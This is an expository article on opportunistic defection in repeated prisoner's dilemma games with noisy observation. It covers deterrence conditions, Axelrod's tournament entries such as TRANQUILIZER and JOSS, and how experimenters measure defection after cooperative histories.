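# Opportunistic defection after a cooperative history in repeated games with noisy observation

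## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and noisy observation

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, so they can reward or punish each other for earlier actions. Game theorists use these games to explain how people and firms cooperate when no contract or court requires them to. The explanation is simplest when all players can see what the others have done. In many real settings, they see only a rough signal of each other's actions, which is sometimes wrong.

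Price-fixing is the classic case. George Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, considered firms that have agreed to keep their prices high. Any one of them gains by secretly charging less, because it draws customers from the others while they keep to the agreed price. The others do not see the price cut, only their own orders, which also rise and fall for many other reasons.

Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler’s Theory of Oligopoly*, illustrate the problem with six sellers who share sixty buyers. Each week every buyer picks a seller by rolling a die, so each seller can expect ten sales. Even if nobody cheats, a seller will make fewer than ten sales in about half the weeks, and fewer than eight in about half of those. If the total number of buyers also varies in ways that no single seller can track, a seller will struggle to tell weak demand from a rival's price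 cut. Responding too early may start a costly price war when nobody has cheated, but waiting lets a real cheat continue for longer.

Stigler estimated how much business a price-cutter could take from its rivals before they noticed. He assumed that a firm becomes suspicious when its losses, and one rival's gains from them, are both so far above average that chance would produce the pair about one time in ten. With ten firms, a hundred buyers, and a 90% chance that a buyer returns to the usual seller, a price-cutter could take about 5% in extra sales from each rival, or roughly 50% from all nine. If the nine pooled their records, the total would drop to about 29%. Cheating also becomes easier to detect over time, since a run of bad luck becomes less believable with every period it lasts. Stigler noted that a firm under suspicion will protest its innocence or blame a disobedient subordinate.

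### Payoffs and the threat of punishment

The price-cutter's choice has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers two prisoners in separate cells the same deal. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Staying silent is cooperation (C) and confessing is defection (D).

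Experiments use many different amounts of money, so Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, convert them all to one scale, on which mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Two numbers then describe the whole game: *g*, the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and *l*, the loss from cooperating with a defector. The payoffs to one player are:

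| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | 1 | −*l* |
| Player plays D | 1 + *g* | 0 |

Both *g* and *l* are positive, so D earns more than C against either move. Suppose cooperating means giving up 2 points to give the partner 8. Two cooperators earn 6 each, a lone defector earns 8 and a lone cooperator loses 2. Dividing by 6 gives *g* = *l* = 1/3. The two are equal whenever C takes a fixed amount from the player and gives the partner a fixed amount. Theorists usually also require *g* − *l* < 1, since otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns defecting as by always cooperating.

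In a single play, a player who cares only about the payoffs defects. Repetition can change this, provided the players do not know which round will be the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round because no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Experimenters avoid this by ending the game at random. After each round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability, δ. The sequence of rounds between the same two players is a supergame, which lasts ten rounds on average when δ = 0.9. Mathematically, it makes little difference whether δ is the chance of another round or a discount that players apply to later payoffs.

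Now suppose that both players see every action exactly, and that the partner follows a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects straight away gets 1 + *g* once and then 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g*, which rearranges to δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

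With *g* = 1/3 the threshold is 1/4, and with *g* = 1 it is 1/2. Delaying defection does not help, because δ is constant and a player faces the same future after any number of rounds of unbroken cooperation. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, a player who returns to C alone gets a payoff of −*l* instead of 0.

Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because always defecting is also an equilibrium (neither player can gain by changing strategy alone). Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on 2,415 subjects who saw each other's moves exactly. By the seventh supergame, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round when the threshold was met and 14% when it was not. One reason more subjects did not cooperate is that the threshold leaves out *l*, which matters a good deal to a player who is unsure of the partner. If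 the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, grim trigger is the better reply only when δ ≥ (*g* + *l*)/(1 + *g* + *l*). For *g* = *l* = 1/3, this raises the minimum δ from 0.25 to 0.4.

These calculations assume that players punish every defection and nothing else. With noisy observation, players may miss a defection or punish cooperation by mistake, and both errors make defection harder to deter.

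### Four kinds of noise

The word "noise" covers several different things in this literature, and they do not give a defector the same cover.

An implementation error changes the action itself. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, give the example of an e-mail that goes unanswered because the local network has failed. To the colleague who sent it, this looks the same as being ignored. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, reproduced this in the laboratory by having a computer reverse some of their subjects' moves, one in eight in most treatments. Subjects learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner's D was a choice or an accident.

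An observation error leaves a player's action unchanged but misreports it to the partner. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) gave subjects a signal of their partner's action that was correct nine times in ten. Cooperation usually produced a good signal (c), and defection usually produced a bad one (d). Subjects' earnings depended on their own action and the signal, so they could not infer their partner's real action from their earnings. Unlike the sender of the lost e-mail, a player misrepresented by a false signal has done nothing wrong, even by accident, and may not know that anything is amiss.

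Payoffs can be noisy even when players see each other's actions. In an experiment reported in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, two cooperators each received either 10.5 cents for certain or a 10.5% chance of a dollar, depending on the treatment. The expected payoff was the same, and players in both treatments saw each other's choices, so they could not mistake a defection for bad luck. Random payoffs still reduced cooperation in the repeated game, which Bereby-Meyer and Roth attribute to slower learning. A fall in cooperation under noise is therefore not, on its own, evidence that players are using the noise to hide defections.

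The fourth kind, reputational noise, affects the record of past conduct that strangers consult. If a courier loses an online seller's parcel, for example, the buyer may leave a bad rating that later customers read as a sign of dishonesty. The record can also miss real cheating, because some cheated buyers leave no rating. Such records matter most in large groups where the same two people seldom meet again. Wolitzky (2022) surveys models of these groups in *Cooperation in Large Societies* and stresses how far cooperation depends on the information that members have.

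### Who sees the signals

Noise also harms cooperation differently depending on what each player sees. Under perfect monitoring, each player sees the partner's actions exactly. Under public monitoring, the signals are noisy but both players see the same ones. Under private monitoring, each player sees only a noisy signal of the partner's action and does not know what the partner has seen.

Suppose two players, Ann and Bob, are both cooperating when a false signal makes Bob look like a defector. If the signals are public, Bob knows what Ann has seen, so he can expect a punishment, wait for it to end, and return to cooperation at a point they both recognize. If the signals are private, Bob doesn't know what Ann has seen, and her punishment looks to him like an unprovoked defection.

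Aoyagi and colleagues describe a further difficulty with private monitoring. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob is cooperating and that he punishes every bad signal. If she sees a bad signal, she should ignore it, because only noise can have produced it, and because if she played D, Bob would probably see a bad signal and punish her. But if Ann ignores bad signals, nothing deters Bob from defecting. So there is no equilibrium in which both cooperate for certain and both punish the first bad signal. In theory, their strategies must include some randomness, so that each keeps some real doubt about the other.

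Stigler's firms are in this position, since each knows its own sales but has to guess its rivals' prices. Firms that all watch a single market price, as in Edward Green and Robert Porter's price-war model, have public monitoring. The subjects in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues also had public monitoring, because both players saw the moves the computer carried out, though not each other's intended moves.

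### The standard strategies, and what one error does to them

A strategy is a rule for what to do after any history of play. Infinitely many exist, but a few recur throughout the experiments. These differ mainly in leniency (continuing to cooperate after a first bad signal) and forgiveness (returning to cooperation after punishing). Where observation is noisy, "played D" in the table below means "appeared to play D".

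| Strategy | Rule | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Play D in every round | No | No |
| Tit-for-tat | Play C first, then copy the partner's last move | No | Yes |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Play C unless the partner played D in both of the last two rounds | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Play C until either player plays D, then D forever | No | No |
| Grim2 | Play C until two rounds in a row contain a D by either player, then D forever | Yes | No |
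| Grim3 | As Grim2, but wait for three such rounds in a row | Yes | No |

Grim trigger is the strongest deterrent when players see actions exactly, and it doesn't reduce cooperators' payoffs, because the punishment never has to start. With noise, it reduces them sharply. If public signals are wrong 10% of the time, at least one of two cooperators will look like a defector in 19% of rounds, and the first such round ends cooperation for good. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that at δ = 0.9 a pair of grim-trigger players would average a payoff of 0.37 per round, compared with 1 without noise.

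Tit-for-tat looks safer. It became famous when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it won both. It never defects first, it answers a defection at once, and it goes back to cooperating as soon as the partner does. Yet a single slip is enough to derail a pair of tit-for-tat players. Suppose that in round 2 Ann means to cooperate and D comes out instead:

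| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | D (meant C) | C | D | C | D |
| Bob | C | C | D | C | D | C |

In round 3 Bob copies Ann's accidental D, while Ann copies Bob's C. In round 4 Ann copies Bob's D, and Bob returns to C. From then on they take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection. Each earns 1 + *g* in one round and −*l* in the next, an average of 1/2 when *g* = *l*, which is half of what they earned before. An observation error starts the same sequence one round later, even though nobody had defected.

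Once two tit-for-tat players are alternating defections, only another error can break the pattern. If a D comes out as C, both players return to cooperation, but if a C comes out as D, both defect until the next error. When errors are equally likely in both directions, the players will in the long run spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of moves. This holds however rare the errors are, although rarer errors make it take longer to reach these proportions.

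*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies. A player using generous tit-for-tat leaves some defections unpunished. A player using contrite tit-for-tat does not retaliate when punished for their own accidental defection. A player using Pavlov switches moves whenever their last payoff was low. If Ann and Bob both use Pavlov, Bob gets a low payoff after Ann's slip and switches to D, while Ann gets a high payoff and stays with D. Both then get low payoffs and switch to C, so cooperation resumes in round 4.

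Tit-for-two-tats handles the slip more simply, by ignoring it. Bob waits for a second D, none comes, and both players cooperate in round 3. But the rule ignores every isolated defection, even a deliberate one. A partner who alternates between D and C never shows two Ds in a row, so is never punished. That partner averages 1 + *g*/2, more than steady cooperation yields, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages (1 − *l*)/2. With *g* = *l* = 1/3, these averages are about 1.17 and 0.33. Fudenberg and colleagues included this alternating strategy among the twenty they looked for in their subjects' play because it exploits tit-for-two-tats.

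## What counts as opportunistic defection and how it is measured

A player who alternates between D and C can exploit a tit-for-two-tats partner from the first round, without ever having cooperated steadily. Opportunistic defection is narrower: the player first builds up a cooperative record, and then defects in the hope that the record or the noise will give protection. The literature has no single agreed definition of it. Four conditions pick out the behaviour at issue:

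1. The player has a cooperative history, having chosen C in every earlier round of the supergame (and in at least one).
2. Nothing has provoked the player, who has seen no bad signal about the partner.
3. The player chose D deliberately.
4. The player expects to gain because the partner will probably not recognize the defection as a choice, or will not punish it.

An experimenter can record a player's earlier choices, the signals the player saw and the new choice. It is much harder to establish that the player expected to escape punishment, which is the main feature that distinguishes opportunistic defection. One test is whether the player would still defect if the partner were certain to notice and respond. Suppose *g* = 1 and δ = 0.3. Cooperation with a grim-trigger partner requires δ to be at least 1/2, so defection gives a higher payoff even when the partner is certain to see it. A player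 who defects in that game is responding to ordinary temptation rather than to noise.

### Related uses of the term

Economists know "opportunism" best from Oliver Williamson's transaction cost economics, a theory of how people organize exchange, for example by contract or within a firm. Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, defines opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile" and acknowledges that this proved controversial. *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (2006) describes the contrast Williamson drew in a 1985 book between opportunism and simple self-interest. People who are merely self-interested disclose their position when asked, describe the facts accurately and keep their word, whereas opportunists withhold or distort information to mislead. A self-interested house seller might bargain hard but would admit, if asked, that the roof leaks.

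Williamson's concept is broader than the four conditions because it includes someone who lies to a stranger before their first deal, when they have no cooperative history. It also does not fit laboratory games perfectly. Subjects usually cannot talk to each other, so a player who defects and lets the partner blame the noise has not lied. The defection still depends on the partner not knowing what happened, and the working definition takes this link between gain and hidden information from Williamson.

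Other authors use "opportunistic" more loosely. Dal Bó reports in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that the prospect of future rounds reduces "opportunistic behavior", by which he means defection in general. By that usage, a player who defects in every round is an opportunist, even though the partner never had any reason to expect cooperation. Reputation theorists use "opportunistic type" for a player who is free to choose whatever gives the highest payoff, in contrast to one committed to a fixed way of acting. The term describes the player's motive, so an opportunistic type may cooperate throughout if that gives the highest payoff.

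In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) called a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect. The eight highest-scoring entries in his first tournament were all nice, and the rest were not. The nice entries averaged between 472 and 504 points a game, while the best of the others averaged only 401. A strategy that defects opportunistically is not nice, but a strategy can also fail to be nice for other reasons. An entry called DOWNING estimated how far its opponent responded to its moves. Its initial estimate was that the opponent would not respond at all, so it defected on the first two moves of every game. Axelrod also wrote that a good strategy should respond promptly to "uncalled for" defections, but he deliberately left that phrase imprecise.

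The false cooperator, who plays C in the first round and D in every later round, is the closest match to opportunistic defection in the experimental literature. Fudenberg and colleagues included it among their strategies because some subjects described it in writing after the experiment. These subjects wanted to make a cooperative first impression and hoped their partner would attribute the later defections to error. Their motive closely matches the working definition, but the strategy matches it less well. It excludes a player who cooperates for six rounds before defecting, or who defects once and then returns to cooperating. It also includes defections made after the partner has started to punish, which are no longer unprovoked.

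### TRANQUILIZER

One of the earliest and clearest examples of opportunistic defection is TRANQUILIZER, a program Craig Feathers submitted to Axelrod's second tournament. According to Axelrod, it cooperated with a cooperative opponent for the first dozen or two dozen moves, then defected once without provocation. If the opponent kept cooperating, TRANQUILIZER defected more often. As long as it averaged at least 2.25 points per move, it never defected twice in a row or on more than a quarter of its moves. It would also defect against an opponent who defected too often.

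In the tournament, players got 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator got 0. Against an opponent who never retaliates, defecting on a quarter of the moves raises TRANQUILIZER's average from 3 to 3.5 and lowers the opponent's from 3 to 2.25. Tit-for-two-tats never retaliates against TRANQUILIZER, but tit-for-tat retaliates on the next move. If TRANQUILIZER is cooperating again by then, it gets 5 points and then 0, instead of the 6 it would have earned from two moves of mutual cooperation.

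JOSS, an entry in the first tournament, lost far more than one point by defecting sooner. It played tit-for-tat except that it defected 10% of the time after the opponent had cooperated. In a 200-move game against tit-for-tat, its first such defection, on move 6, set off alternating retaliation, and another on move 25 led to mutual defection for the rest of the game. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, where steady cooperation would have given them 600 each.

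TRANQUILIZER came 27th in a field of 63. Tit-for-tat won again, while tit-for-two-tats, which would have won the first tournament had anyone entered it, came 24th. Axelrod's explanation is that some entrants had learned from the first tournament to be forgiving, while others had learned that forgiving rules are easy to exploit. The exploitative entries hurt the forgiving ones but gained little, because enough of the remaining entries punished them. TRANQUILIZER did better than tit-for-tat against fewer than a third of the rules it met.

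TRANQUILIZER mattered more for the other entries' rankings than for its own. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving program code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. They confirmed that an entry's scores against just five rules, including the opportunist TRANQUILIZER, predict nearly all the variation in average scores (98% of the variance in Axelrod's analysis and 96% in theirs).

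The tournament had no noise. Every program had an exact record of its opponent's moves, so TRANQUILIZER could not pass off a defection as an accident and depended entirely on its opponent's leniency. The definition therefore has to include defections that go unpunished as well as those that look like noise. Knight and colleagues also ran the original entries with 1% of moves reversed at random, and TRANQUILIZER came 37th and tit-for-tat 28th. TRANQUILIZER's lower rank is weak evidence on whether hidden defection raises a program's score, because the noise also changed how all the other programs treated one another, and many entrants would probably have written their programs differently if they had known about it.

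### Hard cases

If Ann sees a bad signal about Bob and responds with D, she is retaliating, even if Bob had actually cooperated, because provocation depends on what she saw. If Bob did defect but Ann saw a good signal, her next D is unprovoked.

This rule leaves room for pretexts. Suppose signals are wrong 10% of the time and Ann was 95% sure that Bob would cooperate. After a bad signal, the probability that he cooperated anyway is

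(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

Ann should think the signal is probably false. If she defects because it gives her an excuse, her motive is opportunistic, but her move looks exactly like retaliation, so a count of unprovoked defections will miss it.

Pre-emptive defection is harder to tell apart from opportunistic defection. Suppose Ann has chosen C throughout and seen only good signals, but knows that her last move came out as D by accident. She expects Bob to punish her, so she plays D to avoid being the lone cooperator. This could easily happen in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, where the computer told subjects when it had reversed their own move. Grim trigger, as they define it, prescribes this D because it reacts to a defection by either player. Ann meets the first three conditions, but her defection isn't opportunistic, because an opportunist defects because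 she expects to escape punishment.

The payoffs do not help to distinguish exploitation from fear. Fudenberg and colleagues and Aoyagi and colleagues both used games in which *g* = *l*, so the immediate advantage of D is the same under either motive. An experimenter can at least exclude histories in which the player's own moves have already come out, or publicly appeared, as D. With private signals, the player cannot check how their moves appeared to the partner. If signals are wrong 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that the partner has seen at least one bad signal after ten rounds of faithful cooperation, so a nervous player might well defect first.

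Defection near a known end meets the wording of all four conditions if the player has cooperated until then, since no punishment can follow the last round. But the player escapes punishment because of the known end rather than noise, and would do the same under perfect monitoring. These late defections belong in a separate count, which can serve as a benchmark for how many players defect once punishment is impossible. Axelrod made a similar allowance in his first tournament, where everyone knew that games lasted 200 moves. He still classed a rule as nice if it defected first only in the last few moves. For the second tournament, he left entrants unsure of the length.

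Players who defect on the first move fall outside the definition, however exploitative they are, because they have no cooperative history to exploit. David Gladstein's tournament entry TESTER is an example. It defected on the first move to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever defected, TESTER "apologized" by cooperating and played tit-for-tat from then on. Otherwise, it cooperated on the next two moves and then defected on every other move, which tit-for-two-tats did not punish. TRANQUILIZER exploited the same leniency less aggressively, and only after establishing a cooperative relationship.

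A probe made after a cooperative history counts as opportunistic defection. TRANQUILIZER's first defection could lose it a point, as it did against tit-for-tat, and was useful mainly for testing whether further defections would go unpunished. The expected gain still comes from escaping punishment, but it comes later. Someone who defects once out of boredom does not meet the fourth condition, though a record of moves would not show the difference.

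A slip does not count as opportunistic defection, because the player did not choose it. Experimenters can easily exclude the computer's reversals if they have a record of them. Players' own slips are harder to exclude, because the recorded "intended" move is the button the subject pressed. Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision, so they could easily have pressed the wrong key. When a subject took longer than 30 seconds, the computer chose at random, which happened in about one decision in 180.

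The reverse of a slip occurs when a subject chooses D, hoping to get away with it, and the computer changes it to C. The partner loses nothing and suspects nothing, but the choice was still opportunistic.

### Counting defections after clean histories

The most direct measure is the rate at which players defect when their own record and their partner's are clean. Aoyagi and colleagues report how often subjects cooperated after a round in which they had cooperated and received a good signal. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives defection rates of 5.4% under perfect monitoring, 7.8% under public monitoring and 7.9% under private monitoring. The differences are too small to be statistically reliable.

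These rates take into account only the previous round. A subject who saw a bad signal in round 3, let it pass, and defected in round 7 after three good signals would be counted, although the defection might be a delayed response. To study leniency, Aoyagi and colleagues also followed subjects whose records were clean from the start of the supergame. This fits the definition better but leaves fewer observations.

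Even a perfectly clean history does not show why a player defected. Mistakes alone could explain defection rates of 5% to 8% after a clean round. Aoyagi and colleagues estimated their subjects' strategies and found that subjects departed from the best-fitting ones in about 11% of choices under perfect and public monitoring and 15% under private monitoring. Subjects therefore defected after a clean round less often than the average rate of mistakes would suggest.

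Changes in the rate over a supergame can also mislead. Suppose half the players never defect first, while the other half defect with probability 20% at every opportunity. At the first opportunity the overall rate is 10%. Players who defect then drop out of the count because their records are no longer clean, so a growing share of those who remain are players who never defect first. By the fourth opportunity the rate has fallen to 6.8%, even though no player has become more trustworthy.

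### Intended moves, beliefs and explanations

Where the noise changes actions, an observer who sees only the moves carried out will greatly overestimate defection. Take the error rate of one in eight that Fudenberg and colleagues used in most treatments, and suppose that players with clean histories choose D 5% of the time. The computer carries out D in

0.95 × 0.125 + 0.05 × 0.875 ≈ 16%

of those rounds, and players chose only about 27% of these Ds. Fudenberg and colleagues recorded both the intended and the realized moves, and they used the intended ones when estimating strategies. Outside the laboratory such a record seldom exists.

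A player's intended moves show whether they chose D, but not whether they were exploiting the partner or protecting themselves against an expected defection. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs to know the player's beliefs. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* elicited subjects' beliefs about the partner's action in each round and used them to infer which strategies the subjects thought their partners were following. Subjects who used different strategies held different beliefs, and most played sensibly given what they believed. A subject who plays D while thinking the partner is 90% likely to cooperate is almost certainly exploiting the partner. If the subject thinks the chance of cooperation is only 20%, self-protection is the better explanation.

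A player may be sure that the partner will cooperate now and equally sure that retaliation will follow a defection, so a belief about the next move is not a belief about being caught. The inferred beliefs about strategies come closer to what the fourth condition requires, since a player who expects tit-for-two-tats also expects a single defection to go unanswered. The researchers also found that subjects tend to underestimate how many others use uncooperative strategies, which should make pre-emptive defection rarer than it would be if their beliefs were accurate.

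Subjects can also explain their choices themselves. Of these measures, only the written accounts that Fudenberg and colleagues collected show the motive directly. Some subjects said that they had counted on their partner to mistake their defections for errors, but many reported in the same questionnaire that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. Such accounts are good evidence that a motive exists, but they do not reliably show how common it is, because people write them after the event, may remember a haphazard session as a plan, and may prefer not to admit to having tricked anyone.

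### Strategy frequency estimation

Most recent experiments rely on a statistical method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each subject follows one of them in every supergame under study, with occasional mistakes. The method finds the share of subjects using each strategy and the mistake rate that make the observed choices most probable. Dal Bó and Fréchette started with six strategies, Aoyagi and colleagues used fifteen, and Fudenberg and colleagues used twenty.

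Let β be the probability that a subject makes the choice that the strategy prescribes. If *n* of the subject's choices agree with a strategy and *m* do not, the likelihood of those choices under that strategy is

βⁿ(1 − β)ᵐ.

The method calculates this probability for every strategy on the list, weights each result by the strategy's share of the population, and adds them up to get the overall probability of one subject's choices. It then multiplies these overall probabilities across subjects and finds the shares and the β that maximize the product. Aoyagi and colleagues estimated β at 0.89 under perfect and public monitoring and 0.85 under private monitoring. The estimates of Fudenberg and colleagues imply values between 0.88 and 0.91 in the treatments with noise.

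Now take a subject who plays C, C, C, D in a four-round supergame while every signal about the partner is good. With β = 0.89, the likelihoods are:

| Strategy | Prescribed choices | Mistakes needed | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, C, C, C | 1 | 0.89³ × 0.11 ≈ 0.078 |
| False cooperator (CDDD) | C, D, D, D | 2 | 0.89² × 0.11² ≈ 0.010 |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D | 3 | 0.89 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.001 |

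On its face this is opportunistic defection: a clean record on both sides, followed by a D. Yet tit-for-tat explains it eight times as well as the false cooperator does. If the three strategies were equally common, the probability that this subject was playing tit-for-tat would be about 88%. The method treats the defection as a tit-for-tat player's mistake. (Grim trigger and tit-for-two-tats fit exactly as well as tit-for-tat, since they also prescribe C after a clean history.)

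More data of the same kind would make the misclassification worse. A subject who does this in four such supergames is defecting by habit, but with β held at 0.89 the odds in favour of tit-for-tat over the false cooperator rise from 8 to 1 to more than 4,000 to 1. A subject who keeps defecting is also misclassified. Suppose the choices are C, C, C, D, D, D, again with good signals throughout. Under grim trigger, the subject's own D in round 4 calls for defection in every later round, so only that first D counts as a mistake. Grim trigger therefore has a likelihood of 0.061, against 0.008 for the false cooperator, and the opportunist looks like an unforgiving cooperator who made one mistake.

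The error arises because the list has no strategy that cooperates for three rounds and then defects. If the researcher added one, its likelihood for C, C, C, D would be 0.89⁴, or about 0.63, much higher than tit-for-tat's. But an opportunist can first defect in any round, can return to C afterwards, and may decide at random. Each variant is a separate strategy, and the more of them the list includes, the smaller each one's share is likely to be.

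Fudenberg and colleagues checked the method on artificial data from 60 computer players and concluded that it finds strategies used by at least 5% of the population but may miss rarer ones. The threshold may be higher for false cooperators. None of the simulated populations contained any, so the check showed that the method does not produce false positives for this strategy, but did not test how well it detects actual cases. The computer players also followed their strategies almost without mistakes, unlike the human subjects. Both Fudenberg and colleagues and Aoyagi and colleagues estimated the share of false cooperators at or near zero, but those estimates are informative about players who defect from round 2 onwards and provide very little information about anyone who waits longer.

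Random defection is the hardest to detect. A subject who played like JOSS would defect after 10% of the partner's cooperative moves, and the method already allows for a tit-for-tat player departing from the strategy 11% of the time. Bland (2025), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, relaxes the usual assumption that all subjects make mistakes at the same rate. This could help identify supposed tit-for-tat players who depart from the strategy unusually often, though some of them will just be careless. The direction of their departures might be a better clue, because a careless tit-for-tat player should sometimes play C after a bad signal, when the strategy prescribes D, while a player like JOSS departs from tit-for-tat only by defecting.

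## When a defection hidden by noise pays

The theoretical case for expecting opportunistic defection has four steps:

1. Noise weakens the link between defection and punishment, because partners sometimes see a good signal after a defection and a bad signal after cooperation.
2. Partners who value future cooperation let some bad signals pass, so as not to punish accidents.
3. This leniency allows a player to defect occasionally and lose little by it.
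4. A self-interested player who has cooperated so far will therefore sometimes defect.

The most doubtful step in the argument is that partners' leniency makes defection profitable. Whether it does depends on how many bad signals partners let pass and whether the player can predict which ones.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose Ann has been cooperating with Bob and considers defecting once. With *g* = *l*, D earns her *g* more than C in the current round, whatever Bob does. Let *W*(c) be her expected average payoff per round from the next round onwards if Bob sees a good signal, and *W*(d) the same average if he sees a bad one. The difference, Δ*W* = *W*(c) − *W*(d), is how much a bad signal lowers that average. The current round has a weight of 1 − δ and everything after it a weight of δ, which puts the present and the future on one scale. Her immediate gain from defecting is then (1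 − δ)*g*.

If Ann cooperates, Bob sees a bad signal with probability ε. If she defects, he sees one with probability 1 − ε. Defecting therefore raises the chance of a bad signal by 1 − 2ε, and her expected loss is δ(1 − 2ε)Δ*W*. She has no reason to defect as long as

(1 − δ)*g* ≤ δ(1 − 2ε)Δ*W*.

Aoyagi and colleagues use this expression as an equality to describe equilibria in which players are indifferent between C and D. The table applies it to the values in their experiment, δ = 0.9 and *g* = 5/14, at several noise levels. Dividing Δ*W* by 1 − δ converts it into rounds of mutual cooperation.

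| Observation error ε | Chance of a bad signal after C | Chance of a bad signal after D | Smallest Δ*W* that deters | The same in rounds of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.040 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 70% | 0.099 | 1.0 |
| 0.45 | 45% | 55% | 0.397 | 4.0 |

More noise requires heavier punishment, and at ε = 1/2, where the signal is no better than a coin toss, no punishment deters. But at moderate noise the required loss is small. If Bob responds to a bad signal by playing D once, Ann loses 1 + *g*, or about 1.36 rounds' worth of cooperation. At ε = 0.1, an expected loss of half a round's worth is enough to deter her, so Bob needs to retaliate after only about 37% of bad signals. At ε = 0.3 he has to retaliate after about 73% of them, and at ε = 0.45 one round of retaliation is not enough even if he retaliates after every bad signal.

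Leniency alone therefore does not make defection profitable. At ε = 0.1, Bob can overlook more than half of bad signals and still deter Ann, as long as she cannot tell in advance which ones he will overlook. The same threshold applies if Ann does not know what kind of partner she has. If 37% of partners always retaliate once and the rest never do, a single defection gains her nothing on average.

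### Why a partner overlooks the first bad signal

Bob's side of the problem is one of inference. Suppose again that noise reverses one move in eight. Ann has cooperated until now, and Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that she has just switched to defecting in every round. Otherwise, he assumes, she is still cooperating. When her next move comes out as D, Bayes' rule puts the probability that she has switched at

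(0.05 × 7/8) / (0.05 × 7/8 + 0.95 × 1/8) ≈ 0.27.

After one D, an accident is still more likely than intent, by almost three to one. A defector is seven times as likely as a cooperator to produce a D, so each further consecutive D multiplies the odds of intent by seven. The probability of intent rises to 72% after two Ds and 95% after three.

Whether Bob should retaliate also depends on what he would lose by punishing an innocent partner. With *g* = *l* = 1/3, playing D earns him an extra 1/3 in the current round whether or not Ann has switched, but if she has not, it may damage a relationship worth keeping. After one bad signal the chance that she is innocent is 73%, so Bob does better to wait if punishing an innocent Ann would lose him more than the value of 0.46 rounds of mutual cooperation (1/3 divided by 0.73). This threshold rises to about 1.2 rounds after two bad signals and more than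 six after three. At δ = 7/8 a pair can expect only seven more rounds, so after three bad signals Bob has little reason to wait. This calculation leaves out how Bob's leniency affects Ann's choices, although an opportunist would exploit that leniency.

Isolated defections are much harder to recognize than repeated ones. If Ann's D is followed by a C, the odds fall by the same factor of seven and Bob's suspicion returns to 5%. If she defects in every round, he needs about four rounds on average to become 95% sure of it, allowing for the defections that noise turns into cooperation. If she instead defects at random in 10% of rounds, he sees D 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a faithful cooperator. Starting from a 5% suspicion that she is doing this, he would need roughly 260 rounds on average to reach 95%, but the game lasts eight rounds on average. However, a player who defects in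 one round out of ten collects the extra *g* only one-tenth as often as a player who always defects.

A cooperative history helps an opportunist by making her partner less suspicious. If Bob initially thinks Ann is equally likely to always defect or always cooperate, two good signals cut the probability he gives to "always defects" to 2%. The same signals are much weaker evidence that she will keep cooperating, because a player who plans to switch later also cooperates at first. If Bob treats her record as proof of her future intentions, he will excuse her first defections too readily.

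### How alternation exploits tit-for-two-tats

Tit-for-two-tats is predictably lenient, so in a game without noise, a player can alternate between D and C against it and never be punished. With noise, the alternating player's intended C sometimes comes out as D and completes a pair of defections. At an error rate of one in eight, the player's last two moves both come out as D in 7/8 × 1/8, or about 11%, of cases, and the tit-for-two-tats player then intends to punish. Against a partner who always tries to cooperate, this happens in under 2% of rounds.

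Ann can reduce the risk if she knows how her own moves came out, as the subjects of Fudenberg and colleagues did. She then defects only when her last move came out as C. With *g* = *l* = 1/3, the average payoffs per round in a long game are:

| Ann's rule against tit-for-two-tats | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Alternate D and C regardless of errors | 1.02 | 0.37 |
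| Defect only after her own move came out as C | 1.08 | 0.35 |

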